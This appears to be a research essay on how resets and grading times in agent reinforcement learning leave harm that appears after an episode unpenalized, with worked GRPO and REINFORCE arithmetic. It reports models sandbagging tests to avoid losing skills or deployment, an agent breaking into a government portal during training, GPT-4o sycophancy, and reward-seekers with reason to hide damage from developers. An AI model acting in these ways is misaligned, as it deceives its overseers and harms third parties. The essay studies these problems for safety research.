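Whether damage that appears after an episode can affect training depends mostly on what the environment resets between episodes. If the reset is partial, damage from one episode can lower the reward in another. Suppose every run of a software agent starts on a fresh machine, but all runs share one backup server. A deletion in one run can then make a restore fail in another. Population-based training, or a bootstrapping learner that can observe the server, might learn from that failure, but REINFORCE penalizes the run that tried to restore the file instead of the run that deleted it.

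A full reset, which also clears the agent's memory, prevents damage that has not yet appeared from affecting training through these routes. If every 30-day episode starts with a new pump, a service skipped in training never leads to a failure, so bootstrapping, Q-learning or an outer loop has no penalty to pass back. Selection among controllers then makes the neglect worse, because the ones that skip the most services have the highest returns. Developers may still learn about the failures from pumps in real use, but only after training the controller.

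## Episodes and grading in the training of language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by writing commands, searches or code and reading the results. Developers often train such agents with a full reset between runs. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives each run of its terminal agent its own sandbox, a temporary machine in the cloud. When the agent finishes or reaches a limit, an automatic verifier tests the result and fixes the score at that moment, the grading time. The system then shuts the sandbox down. If the agent left something on the machine that would have failed a week later, that failure never happens, because the machine no longer exists.

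### One score for the whole run

Most of the recent published methods give a run a single score at the end. The usual way to learn from it is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek developed and which needs no value function. The model attempts the same task G times, and a grader gives attempt i a score rᵢ. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

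This advantage applies to every token the model wrote in attempt i. Training makes all of those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 16 attempts per problem and scores a correct answer 1 and anything else −1. If 12 of the 16 attempts are correct, the scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Every token of a correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.58, and every token of a wrong one gets −1.73, including the sensible steps before the mistake. *A Brief Overview* (2026) gives this as the reason it is so hard to credit particular tokens.

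If the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, the return after every action is the final score, so REINFORCE and GRPO both treat all the actions alike. GRPO also compares each run with the others in its group and limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. A discount factor below 1 would give the last tokens the most credit and the early tokens of a long run almost none. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 1 for its agents because the environment usually gives a reward only for the final outcome.

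Other reports from 2026 describe much the same setup. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with GRPO. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sparse final reward with γ = 1 as typical of long agent tasks, and *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets all intermediate task rewards to zero and caps the number of interactions. *DAPO* states that the developers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training, so the largest companies may train differently from these published recipes.

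### What a late cost does to the score

Suppose a terminal agent is short of disk space, and the verifier tests only whether a program builds. In 16 attempts, eight delete an old backup, and six of those succeed. The other eight keep the backup, and two succeed. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for attempts that delete the backup and −0.5 for those that keep it, so training makes deletion more likely. If someone needs the backup next month, its loss does not affect any of the 16 scores.

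Grading acts like a fixed time limit with no discounting (γ = 1). If an agent deletes a file and this breaks the build 50 commands later in the same episode, the low score applies in full to the deletion.

However, the verifier also has to test for the damage. Yang and colleagues score a run by the number of tests it passes, and the median task has only four. They also reject tasks with hidden requirements, which the verifier checks but the instructions don't mention. This rule is sensible, since without it agents would be penalized for failing criteria they had never seen. But if a task asks only for a working build, a test that an old backup still exists might well count as a hidden requirement. The rule could therefore remove some of the tasks that penalize side effects.

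Dividing by the standard deviation creates a separate problem with rare, severe damage. Suppose one deletion in 50 leads to a failed restore during the run, and the grader subtracts 200 when that happens. The expected penalty for deleting is 4, while the higher success rate adds only 0.5, so plain REINFORCE would train the agent to keep the backup. In GRPO, a single attempt far below the other 15 gets an advantage of about −√15, or −3.9, whether the grader subtracts 200 or 200 million.

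With eight deletions in each group, about 85 percent of groups contain no failed restore, and in those groups deletion still averages +0.5. In most of the other groups it averages about −0.26. The average over all groups is roughly +0.4, so GRPO learns to delete the backup. With a discount factor, a severe enough harm can make up for its small weight, but group normalization prevents this because greater severity stops having an effect once one score dominates the spread. Xue and colleagues limit the effect of severity more directly by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

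A penalty shared by the whole group has no effect. If the model deletes the backup in all 16 attempts and the grader subtracts 5 from each score, the mean also falls by 5 and the advantages stay the same. The model has to keep the backup in at least one attempt before GRPO can train it to prefer doing so.

### Methods that divide the credit differently

Some developers still train a value function. Yang and colleagues use PPO with a critic as large as the agent, which has 122 billion parameters. A run's score is the number of tests passed divided by 20, and is given as the reward at the last token. With γ = λ = 1, an action's advantage is the final score minus the score the critic predicted before the action. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 before the agent finds a bug and 0.6 afterwards, and the run ends with a score of 0.5. Finding the bug then has an advantage of +0.3, and the next action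 has an advantage of −0.1.

This critic divides the credit within a run more finely, but it doesn't change when the run is graded, because it learns to predict the verifier's score. In the earlier chain of states, bootstrapping could carry a penalty past the cutoff because other episodes continued from there. It can't do that here, because no run can continue from a sandbox that no longer exists.

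Yang and colleagues tried GRPO on the same tasks before settling on PPO. It solved 46 of 89 test tasks after 10 updates and the same number after 20. PPO raised the success rate from 49.4 to 64.0 percent, but over a much longer run, so the comparison is weak evidence about GRPO's limits. They explain that on hard tasks all attempts in a group often fail, which leaves GRPO no difference to learn from, and that a group has to wait for its slowest attempt.

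Another approach keeps the group comparison and adds credit for individual steps. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* estimates how much each step improved the expected outcome, so a useful action can get positive credit even if the run later fails. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* adds a local advantage with an adjustable weight. Both methods base credit on the final outcome, so neither can penalize an action for damage that appears after grading.

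A few methods do discount within a run. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, train a model to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and to improve them over several turns. The grader scores the kernel from each turn. A wrong kernel gets 0, and a correct one gets 0.3 plus its speed relative to a baseline. During training there are four turns, and the reward for turn t is

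Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, with γ = 0.4

With γ = 0.4, a wrong first draft that leads to a kernel with a score of 1.3 on the next turn earns 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. The researchers first rewarded each turn only for its own kernel, but this gave no credit to poor drafts that led to good kernels. Giving every turn the best score in the run ignored what each turn had contributed. Of the versions they compared, the discounted sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, while a version that used the discounted maximum did better with γ = 0.8 and fewer turns.

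A discount factor of 0.4 is steep. If a change on the first turn gains 1 and causes a loss on the fourth, the loss has a weight of 0.064 and must exceed 15.6 to outweigh the gain. Discounting here applies only between turns. All tokens in a turn get the same advantage, even when there are more than 16,000 of them.

### Runs that hit a limit

A run may stop because the model has reached its limit on tokens, steps or time. In Gymnasium's terms this is a truncation, because the run could have continued. A learner with a value function could add an estimate of the reward that would have followed, but GRPO has no value function.

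*DAPO* initially gave a low score to any response that exceeded the token limit. This treated truncation as termination with a penalty, and it penalized sound reasoning for being too long. The developers then masked these responses so that they contributed nothing to the update, which raised the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 percent.

Masking differs from both termination and truncation because the algorithm computes no target for the run. It works well for mathematics, where an unfinished proof does no harm, but for an agent it can discard evidence of damage. If an agent deletes a backup, finds that it needs the file and spends the rest of its tokens trying to recreate it, masking removes the run in which the deletion caused harm.

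The final *DAPO* recipe also uses a gradual penalty. With L for the length of the response in tokens, it adds to the score

0 if L ≤ 16,384

−(L − 16,384)/4,096 if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480

−1 if L > 20,480

Accuracy rose from 38 to 41 percent when the developers added this penalty to the two changes they had already made. Xue and colleagues use a similar penalty. In the middle range, 500 more tokens lower the reward by 0.12, while a right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one. An agent might have used those 500 tokens to check who still uses a backup. If the check never improves the final score, the length penalty trains the agent to skip it.

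When an agent reaches its limit, Yang and colleagues run the verifier on whatever it has produced. This is an ordinary termination, since the run gets credit for the tests it passes and nothing for what it might have done next. They also launch 560 runs for each update, use the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest. They acknowledge that the cancelled runs come mostly from the hardest kinds of task. I think this rule may also remove a disproportionately large share of slow damage, because such damage has the most time to appear in the longest runs.

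| What happens to the run | What the update uses | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as a failure | A fixed low score | Termination with a penalty |
| Penalized for length | The score minus a growing penalty | Termination with a cost for time |
| Graded unfinished | The score for the work so far | Termination |
| Masked or cancelled | Nothing | None |

### When a summary replaces the history

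When a long run doesn't fit into the model's context window, the software around the model replaces the older text with a summary, and the agent continues from there. This makes it less obvious where an episode ends, because the text in the context window, the piece of text used for training and the period covered by the score may all start and end at different points.

Yang and colleagues split such a run into chunks and give every chunk the score of the whole run. If the agent deletes a file in the first chunk and a test fails after the third because the file is missing, the first chunk also gets the low score. The incentivized episode, in the previous section's terms, therefore spans all three chunks. If the developers scored each chunk separately at its end, the failed test would not lower the first chunk's score, and each summary would act as the end of an episode.

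The other methods place these boundaries differently. Xue and colleagues build a new prompt for every step from the current state but give all steps the final score. Baronio and colleagues make each turn a separate training sample and replace the earlier reasoning with a short summary, but each turn's reward still includes discounted rewards from later turns. We therefore can't tell from the number of training samples how far into the future consequences count toward the reward.

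A summary can still leave out what the agent needs to prevent or repair damage. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, 98.3 percent of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length did not fit the available space, and the agents kept only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, the agents' average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs reached their time limit. An agent that has lost its history this way may no longer know that it deleted a backup, so it can't warn anybody or restore the backup, even if the score later penalizes the deletion.

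### Tokens, steps and calendar time

Limits on a run can be set in tokens, interactions with the environment, or time. *DAPO* limits a response to 20,480 tokens. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* limits the number of interactions with the environment. Yang and colleagues' agent can take more than 300 turns, but it also has a time limit of 3,600 seconds, and the verifier has another 900 seconds.

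Token count and elapsed time can advance at very different rates. An agent can write 20,000 tokens of reasoning while nothing on the machine changes, or use a few tokens to start a program that runs for an hour. Raising the token limit lets the agent reason for longer, but it doesn't necessarily give a consequence more time to appear, because some consequences, such as a failed restore or an expired certificate, depend on calendar time.

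Damage done by Yang and colleagues' agent affects the score only if it appears within 75 minutes, even if the agent acts at the very start. A request for the deleted backup 30 days later would come after more than 500 times that limit. Letting damage persist between runs would not help much, because the whole training took about 110 updates of roughly an hour each, or four and a half days without interruptions. By Carlsmith's upper bound, a consequence 30 days after an action could not have affected training by any route.

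### How long training runs last

Some developers may train on much longer runs. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said he did not expect developers to use reinforcement learning on runs of a year, and suggested "a week or a month at most". He was discussing which goals models are likely to learn, and stressed that his opinions were his own and not the company's. According to a note from the host, the interview took place before Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so Shah made the estimate some time before it was published. It is an informed guess about the maximum length of a run, not the typical length.

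OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described models in use whose actions "may unfold autonomously over hours, days, or even weeks". These durations may not apply to training. OpenAI wrote that it had trained one such model for long-running tasks, but did not say how long the training runs were.

An agent can run for longer in use than it did in training. Baronio and colleagues trained a model on four turns and tested it on eight, and it kept improving its kernels in the additional turns. Hopper learned to hop for two hours from episodes of less than two seconds. An agent that can summarize its history and continue may work for a week after training on runs of an hour. But its training would contain no example of an action whose bad effects first appeared on the third day.

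OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This suggests that ability in short runs does not carry over perfectly to long ones. We can't tell from this how long the additional training runs were.

Long episodes also slow training. If each of 110 updates had to wait for week-long episodes, training would take more than two years. Developers can reduce the delay by overlapping episodes or making fewer updates, but it is still a strong reason to grade early. Even grading after a month would miss a harm that takes a week to appear if the agent caused it in the final week.

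### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots can have much shorter episodes. OpenAI trains its chatbots by giving the model a prompt, rating its response and making highly rated responses more likely. The rating covers one response, even though that response may influence what the user does for weeks.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

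OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a reply encourages a rash decision, the user can give it a thumbs-up long before the decision turns out badly. The approval is b in the shortcut, and the later harm has no weight unless another part of the reward accounts for it.

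The delay was probably only part of the problem. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and it initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A good grader can recognize flattery from the reply alone, without waiting for its consequences. OpenAI also did not report an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so we cannot tell how much they contributed.

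The checks before release relied on early signals too. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The results were good, and the company released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

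## Does an agent trained this way disregard damage that comes later?

The cutoffs described so far lead to a simple argument about late damage, meaning harm that an agent causes during an episode but that appears only after the episode has ended. The argument has four premises:

1. Some damage appears after the last moment at which any reward depends on it.
2. The training updates then carry no information about that damage.
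3. Training therefore doesn't directly penalize the agent for causing it.
4. Where the damaging action raises the reward within the episode, training reinforces the action.

A modest conclusion is that these rewards, which are only one part of training, do not teach the agent to be careful about late damage. A much stronger conclusion is that the finished agent is indifferent to late damage, and would delete an old backup for a trivial gain even if it knew that someone would need the file next month. The stronger conclusion follows only if nothing else has shaped how the agent treats backups.

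### What an update can reflect

Suppose a terminal agent deletes a backup and passes every test in two runs that are identical up to grading. A month later, somebody needs the backup from one run but not the other. Both runs produce the same training update, because the failed restore falls outside what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode.

An update can't reflect a failure that hasn't happened yet, but it can carry some information about that failure by reflecting something that tends to accompany it. For example, a neglected pump may vibrate for weeks before its bearing breaks. If the vibration starts before the episode ends and the reward function penalizes it, neglecting the pump lowers the agent's reward within that episode.

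How much such a warning sign helps is easy to work out. Let the sign appear with probability h if the agent takes the shortcut and with probability f if it doesn't, and let the reward function subtract m whenever the sign appears. The shortcut has an expected return of b − hm and the careful action has −fm, so the shortcut wins when

(h − f) · m < b

With b = 1, m = 5, h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the left side is 2.5 and the controller services the pump. A sensor that goes off equally often in both cases gives no protection, however large the penalty.

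However, the controller learns to avoid the vibration, which is only a sign of the damage. Suppose it can run the pump at a speed that reduces the vibration without helping the bearing, so that h falls to 0.2. The left side is then 0.5, and skipping the service once again gives the higher return.

The same formula covers a grader who anticipates harm, with h as the chance that the grader objects to a deletion and f as the chance of a false alarm. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes roughly this kind of grader, an evaluator that reads the full record of an agent's run and judges whether the agent's actions and their consequences pose risks, such as financial harm or a breach of privacy. A separate evaluator scores how helpful the agent was. The paper uses these scores to compare agents, but a developer could include a similar risk score in the reward, and the agent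 could then lose points for the deletion on the day it happened.

Graders can't predict everything, though. Carlsmith gives the example of a grader who can see that a model's decisions will probably make a company successful in three years, but can't tell whether they will also cause many harmful side effects. A reward given after three years could take those side effects into account. So h may be high for familiar harms and close to zero for a harm that nobody has thought of. The modest conclusion still applies to whatever the grader fails to predict.

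### Harm that happens in time but is discovered late

Damage done during a run can also be left out of the reward because nobody notices it before grading. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent broke in on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12, up to 54 days later, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 29 days after that.

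The agency hadn't noticed either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the incidents occurred "during internal training and evaluation", but does not specify whether this run was used to update the model. If it was, and if a grader set its final score when the run ended, the discovery came weeks too late to lower that score.

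The case only illustrates this delay and doesn't show what caused the model's behavior. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model was researching spending on medicines for skin conditions, had difficulty getting the figures, and then took actions it wasn't authorized to take. An agent trained on very long episodes might have done the same, and a monitor that flagged the break-in at once would have given a grader something to penalize within the run.

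### Penalties for similar harms

An agent might also learn to avoid late damage because training penalized it for similar damage that appeared early. Suppose a terminal agent can delete files in many situations. Each deletion earns a reward of 1, but in 30 percent of the situations the missing file breaks something before grading, which subtracts 5. If the agent treats all deletions alike, deleting has an average return of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. The agent learns to leave files alone, including old backups whose loss would have hurt somebody a month later.

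This protection lasts only as long as the agent treats all the files alike. An agent that can tell files in use from old backups can delete only the backups, which earns it 0.7 per situation on average, compared with 0 for never deleting anything. Training therefore rewards the agent for learning to make this distinction, and once it does, the backups are no longer protected.

A more capable learner seems more likely to learn that the grader penalizes early harms but not late ones, especially over a long training run. Care may therefore not generalize from early harms to late ones as models improve. A better model may understand more fully why deleting things is bad, or it may learn more precisely which deletions the grader penalizes. The reward doesn't favor the first kind of learning over the second unless the grader's checks are too unpredictable for the agent to learn where they stop.

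### When the damage pays

Training reinforces a damaging action only if the action raises the agent's score within the episode. Deleting the backup raises the score when the disk is full and the program won't build otherwise. When there is plenty of free space, deletion doesn't raise the score, so the scores don't lead training to make it more likely.

The agent also has to try the action before training can reinforce it. For a one-parameter policy that gains 1 from the shortcut, the average REINFORCE update is again αp(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the shortcut. If we set α = 0.1 and treat this average push as steady, the number of updates needed to bring the shortcut to 50 percent is roughly:

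| Initial probability of the shortcut | Updates to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 130 |
| 1% | 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |

A model that almost never deletes backups when reinforcement learning begins may therefore finish training without learning that deletion earns more reward. The shortcut has the same reward advantage in the last row as in the first, so the difference comes entirely from what the model was like before training.

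GRPO can close the gap much faster. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and the only successful one deleted the backup, that attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9. GRPO therefore reinforces rare shortcuts most strongly on hard tasks, where honest attempts mostly fail.

### From "not taught" to "indifferent"

A language model may protect a backup even if failed restores never affect its reward because they happen after the verifier runs. It starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a huge amount of human text, in which people keep backups, apologize for losing them and complain about colleagues who deleted them. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and they train some toward a consistent character. A prompt may also tell the agent not to delete anything. The stronger conclusion, that the agent disregards later damage, would be reasonable for a learner that starts with nothing,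 such as a lookup table full of zeros, because only a reward could teach it to protect a backup.

These influences don't guarantee that the agent will be careful. Pretraining text also includes many people who cut corners before a deadline, and the graders in character training may judge a reply without knowing what came of it. But the influences are enough that we can't conclude an agent disregards later damage just because its rewards omit it. If the rewards in one part of training don't reflect late damage, the agent's behavior there depends on what it learned elsewhere and how far that carries over.

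Carlsmith argues that goals don't have time limits by default. Suppose developers train a model to solve math problems and give it five minutes for each. A natural goal for it to learn is to get the problem solved, and that goal doesn't include the five-minute limit. Developers would have to do extra work to make the model indifferent to what happens afterwards, and they may not know how.

But he points out that training doesn't directly push the model toward such a goal, and penalizes the goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century would score badly, even if the letter made a solution more likely.

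An agent that wants the backup to exist next month can keep it on a half-empty disk without lowering its score, so training doesn't discourage that concern. On a full disk, keeping the backup makes the build fail, so training discourages the agent from acting on the concern. The agent may learn an exception only for full disks, or it may become readier to delete things in general. A developer can't tell which has happened from the scores on full disks, and would have to look at how the agent behaves in other situations where being careful lowers its score.

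Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time, but a model in training may measure time only in steps, tokens or keystrokes. It might learn to finish a task within 100 keystrokes, and it is unclear how many days that limit would equal once the model worked in the real world. He takes this uncertainty as a reason to expect more goals that extend beyond the episode, since staying within it would require a limit in calendar time specifically.

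A model may also develop long-term goals through reflection. Training may leave it with a tangle of habits and impulses that has no definite time horizon, and the model may later work out what it "really wants". Some people have come to care about the very distant future in this way. Carlsmith doubts that the human example reveals much about AI systems, because many people never reflect like this, and many who do still choose near-term goals.

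Carlsmith thinks episode length makes some difference. In a month-long episode, the model gets practice reasoning about consequences weeks away and probably learns to predict them better. He suspects that such a model is more likely to end up with goals that outlast the episode, though he says he has trouble justifying the intuition, and he isn't convinced that "five minutes" is a simpler limit to learn than "a month". He also lists training on shorter tasks among the fairly simple ways to reduce the risk of scheming, which conflicts with the obvious remedy for late damage, making episodes longer.

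### Agents that seek reward

A model can care about what happens after the episode ends and still not object to damage that comes later. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants to collect gold coins over all time. Such a model would ruin a fishery or delete a backup if this brought in more coins.

The same goes for an agent that seeks reward. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Rohin Shah agrees that developers could fairly easily train models to deceive them by accident. But if the runs last a week, he expects that by default the model learns to cheat where it can so that its score is high after about a week. A plan to take over the world would need a goal with a much longer horizon. He considers it plausible that deception learned on short tasks generalizes to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules it out, but he doesn't expect it by default.

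Shah finds this fairly reassuring about AI takeover. Short horizons make takeover less likely, but they don't reduce the risk of late damage. If a model is optimizing for a high score at the end of the week, a restore that fails the week after doesn't affect that score, and the model can cause the failure without any long-term goal.

Others expect at least some reward-seeking models to value reward beyond the current episode. An on-episode reward-seeker values only the reward that will reinforce its current behavior, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker also values reward that goes to later runs or to other copies of the model. If a model deployed in the near future seeks reward, one tentative forecast from 2026 gives a 55 percent chance that it is an on-episode reward-seeker. The forecast gives a 25 percent chance that it is a beyond-episode reward-seeker that hides its motives during training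 so that training won't change them, and a 20 percent chance that it is a beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't hide them.

The argument for the 55 percent is that training episodes will increasingly affect one another. If several copies of a model work on the same code and each is scored on its own part, a copy that helps the others at its own expense scores lower. The argument for the other 45 percent rests partly on pretraining. People usually write about an AI model under a single name, so a model might think of all its copies as itself. Both figures are personal credences, and nobody has measured the quantities behind them.

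Carlsmith also gives a figure of about 25 percent, but his is the chance that an advanced, goal-directed model that understands its situation would be performing well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power. His estimate isn't conditional on the model seeking reward, so neither estimate supports the other.

For the backup, what an agent values matters more than how far ahead it values it. Suppose that deleting the file raises the current score, and compare three agents that act on what they value:

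| What the agent values | No reward ever reflects the failed restore | A later run loses reward because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | Deletes | Deletes |
| Reward in later episodes too | Deletes | Keeps the file if the later loss is larger, or hides the deletion if that avoids the loss |
| That people can restore their files | Keeps | Keeps |

The longer horizon changes behavior only in the right-hand column, where it gives the agent a reason to prevent the loss of reward by any means, including hiding the damage. If developers would lower the reward after finding a missing backup, an agent that values later reward has a reason to keep them from finding out. An agent that values only the current episode has no such reason once its score is fixed, so the longer horizon could make late damage harder to discover.

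### Tests for preferences that reach past the run

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for signs that models give something up now for the sake of what happens later. It gave models multiplication problems. In one version, the model read in a document that a high score would lead the developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic before releasing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly all the problems when it had reason to do well, but only about a third when it had read that it would lose the skill if it succeeded. It sometimes underperformed like this even when the prompt gave it no goal to protect, apparently to remain useful to people.

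In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found related behavior in OpenAI's o3. In one case, the model learned that it might not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test, and decided to get some answers wrong. The Apollo researchers systematically varied the set-up to test whether o3 was only following instructions or was confused about the task. They argue that neither fully explains the results, and that an explanation must include preferences about what happens after the current run.

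That is good evidence that models trained on limited episodes can act for the sake of later consequences, but it doesn't show how common such preferences are. The documents explicitly described a later consequence, and a model in ordinary use seldom comes across information about what will happen to it later. Models also don't seem to seek out more tasks, which one might expect if they strategically valued completing tasks. Shah says that most current examples of scheming look to him like a model playing the part of an evil AI from science fiction, or like a model pursuing a sensible intermediate aim in a way that may or may not count as misaligned.

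The later consequence in these tests was also a change to the model itself, such as losing a skill or not being released. A model could care about such changes without caring about a stranger's backup. A closer test would give an agent a task in which a quicker method passes every check but breaks something a month later, and would vary only whether the breakage happens before or after grading. If agents chose the quicker method equally often in both cases, the timing of the reward would not be guiding their choice.

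### Would a capable agent foresee the damage?

A natural objection is that the argument underestimates capable agents. A model that can write software can surely work out that someone may later need a deleted backup, so it doesn't need a penalty to learn this.

An agent may foresee later damage and still have no reason to avoid it. Suppose deleting a file raises an agent's score at the end of the run by 1 but causes a loss of 200 next month. If the agent picks the action with the highest final score, it will delete the file even if it predicts the loss with complete accuracy, because that score doesn't include the loss. An agent that gives the loss even 1 percent of its true weight counts it as 2 and keeps the file. Better foresight makes only the second agent more careful.

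Foresight does help an agent that already has some reason to care. A well-meaning agent may delete a backup because it doesn't know what the file is for, and training on longer tasks or better text could fix that. Foresight can also lead an agent that doesn't care about the backup to keep it, if the agent thinks its grader may check. If the agent gains b by deleting the file and thinks there is a probability r that the grader will find it missing and subtract m, it keeps the file whenever rm exceeds b. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, the break-even point is a 20 percent chance.

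It stops working where the agent can predict that nobody will check in time, and a capable agent should be better at predicting this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses models that want to do well in training and evaluation, a family that includes reward-seekers. It argues that such models try to do good work only in ways that someone might check. They may guess at the criteria and aim for all the likely ones, but they have no reason to put effort into anything else. Many of them would also be short-sighted in calendar time, because their success in training depended only on fairly immediate results. They might not even mind being caught eventually.

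Redwood Research describes the analysis as speculative and gives other explanations for work that only looks good. A model may lack the skills for tasks that are hard to check, because it had no useful feedback on them in training. It may also put in little effort because a length penalty favored short answers. To help tell whether an agent failed to recognize a loss or gave it no weight, a developer can ask it beforehand who might still need the backup file. If it names the right people and deletes the file anyway, ignorance doesn't explain the deletion. If it keeps the file, the result is harder to interpret, because the question may have prompted caution that the agent wouldn't otherwise have shown.

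## Ways to make an agent answer for later damage

An agent that foresees a failed restore but gives it no weight has no reason to keep the backup unless the failure affects its reward. Raising the discount factor γ does not help if the failure comes after grading. Developers can instead wait for the damage and revise the score, simulate the damage before they set the score, penalize the agent for the state it leaves behind, or have someone judge each action before the agent takes it.

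### Waiting for the outcome

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company that uses human feedback to train one powerful model on many kinds of task. A commenter on the post suggests that such a company would probably keep editing its rewards. The model would get a best-guess reward as soon as an episode ended, so that training would not slow down, and the company would correct that reward whenever it learned more. Even if episodes lasted only an hour, their final rewards could reflect events months later. The commenter expects companies to do this as a matter of course, because it would improve every evaluation a little and teach the model to plan further ahead.

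In REINFORCE, a correction is simple to write down. If the first score was r₀ and the revised score is r₁, the learner makes a second update for each action in the run:

θ ← θ + α(r₁ − r₀) ∇ ln π(A | S, θ)

A deletion that gained 1 and later caused a loss of 200 has r₀ = 1 and r₁ = −199, so the correction is −200. If the policy has not changed between the two updates, they add up to the single update the learner would have made with the right score from the start.

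Over a month, however, the policy can change a lot. Suppose the agent initially deletes backups half the time, the learner makes one update an hour with α = 0.1, and restores fail 30 days after the deletion. The learner makes 720 updates before the first correction arrives. If we again treat the average push as steady, the agent will by then delete backups about 98 percent of the time. The corrections have to undo this increase, and they concern choices made by a much older version of the policy.

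Developers also have to trace each failure to the run that caused it. Yang and colleagues launched 560 runs for each of about 110 updates, so any of some 60,000 runs could have caused a missing file. Waiting for damage to appear doesn't help if it can't develop, as in their sandboxes, which the system shuts down after grading.

Two cutoffs remain even with good records. Suppose developers keep scores open for W days and make their last update on day U. A cost that arrives D days after an action on day t has the weight

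w(D) = 1 if D ≤ W and t + D ≤ U, and w(D) = 0 otherwise

The second condition is Carlsmith's upper bound on the incentivized episode. If training lasts 90 days and restores fail 30 days after a deletion, deletions in the last third of training are not penalized. Developers could catch these cases by continuing to make corrections for 30 days after the last run, but this would delay the model's release by a month.

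The discussion contains no experiment, and another participant doubts that companies would work this way. A company in a race would favor quick training, so its model would probably be more short-sighted than the company's leaders.

### Simulating the outcome

A simulation can produce a later outcome in seconds. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of simulated outcomes on chatbots that advise customers. These chatbots usually learn from ratings that users give right after the conversation, when users can only guess how the advice will turn out. A chatbot can raise its ratings by making users too optimistic, much as GPT-4o could earn a thumbs-up for encouraging a rash decision.

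In their method, the user first acts on the advice, for example by buying a television. A language model serving as a world model then simulates what happens next, such as the user finding out that the television lacks 8K resolution. An evaluator rates the chatbot only after this simulation. The world model is not given the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by praising the product. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot has no incentive to cause them.

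The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with 10,000 training examples for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the evaluator and the world. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the full table of features, so the user had to ask about them.

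They measured what the customer actually got as "true utility". A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough gets 0.67. Satisfaction ratings are also on a scale from −1 to 1. The results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task were:

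| Training method | Feedback given | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
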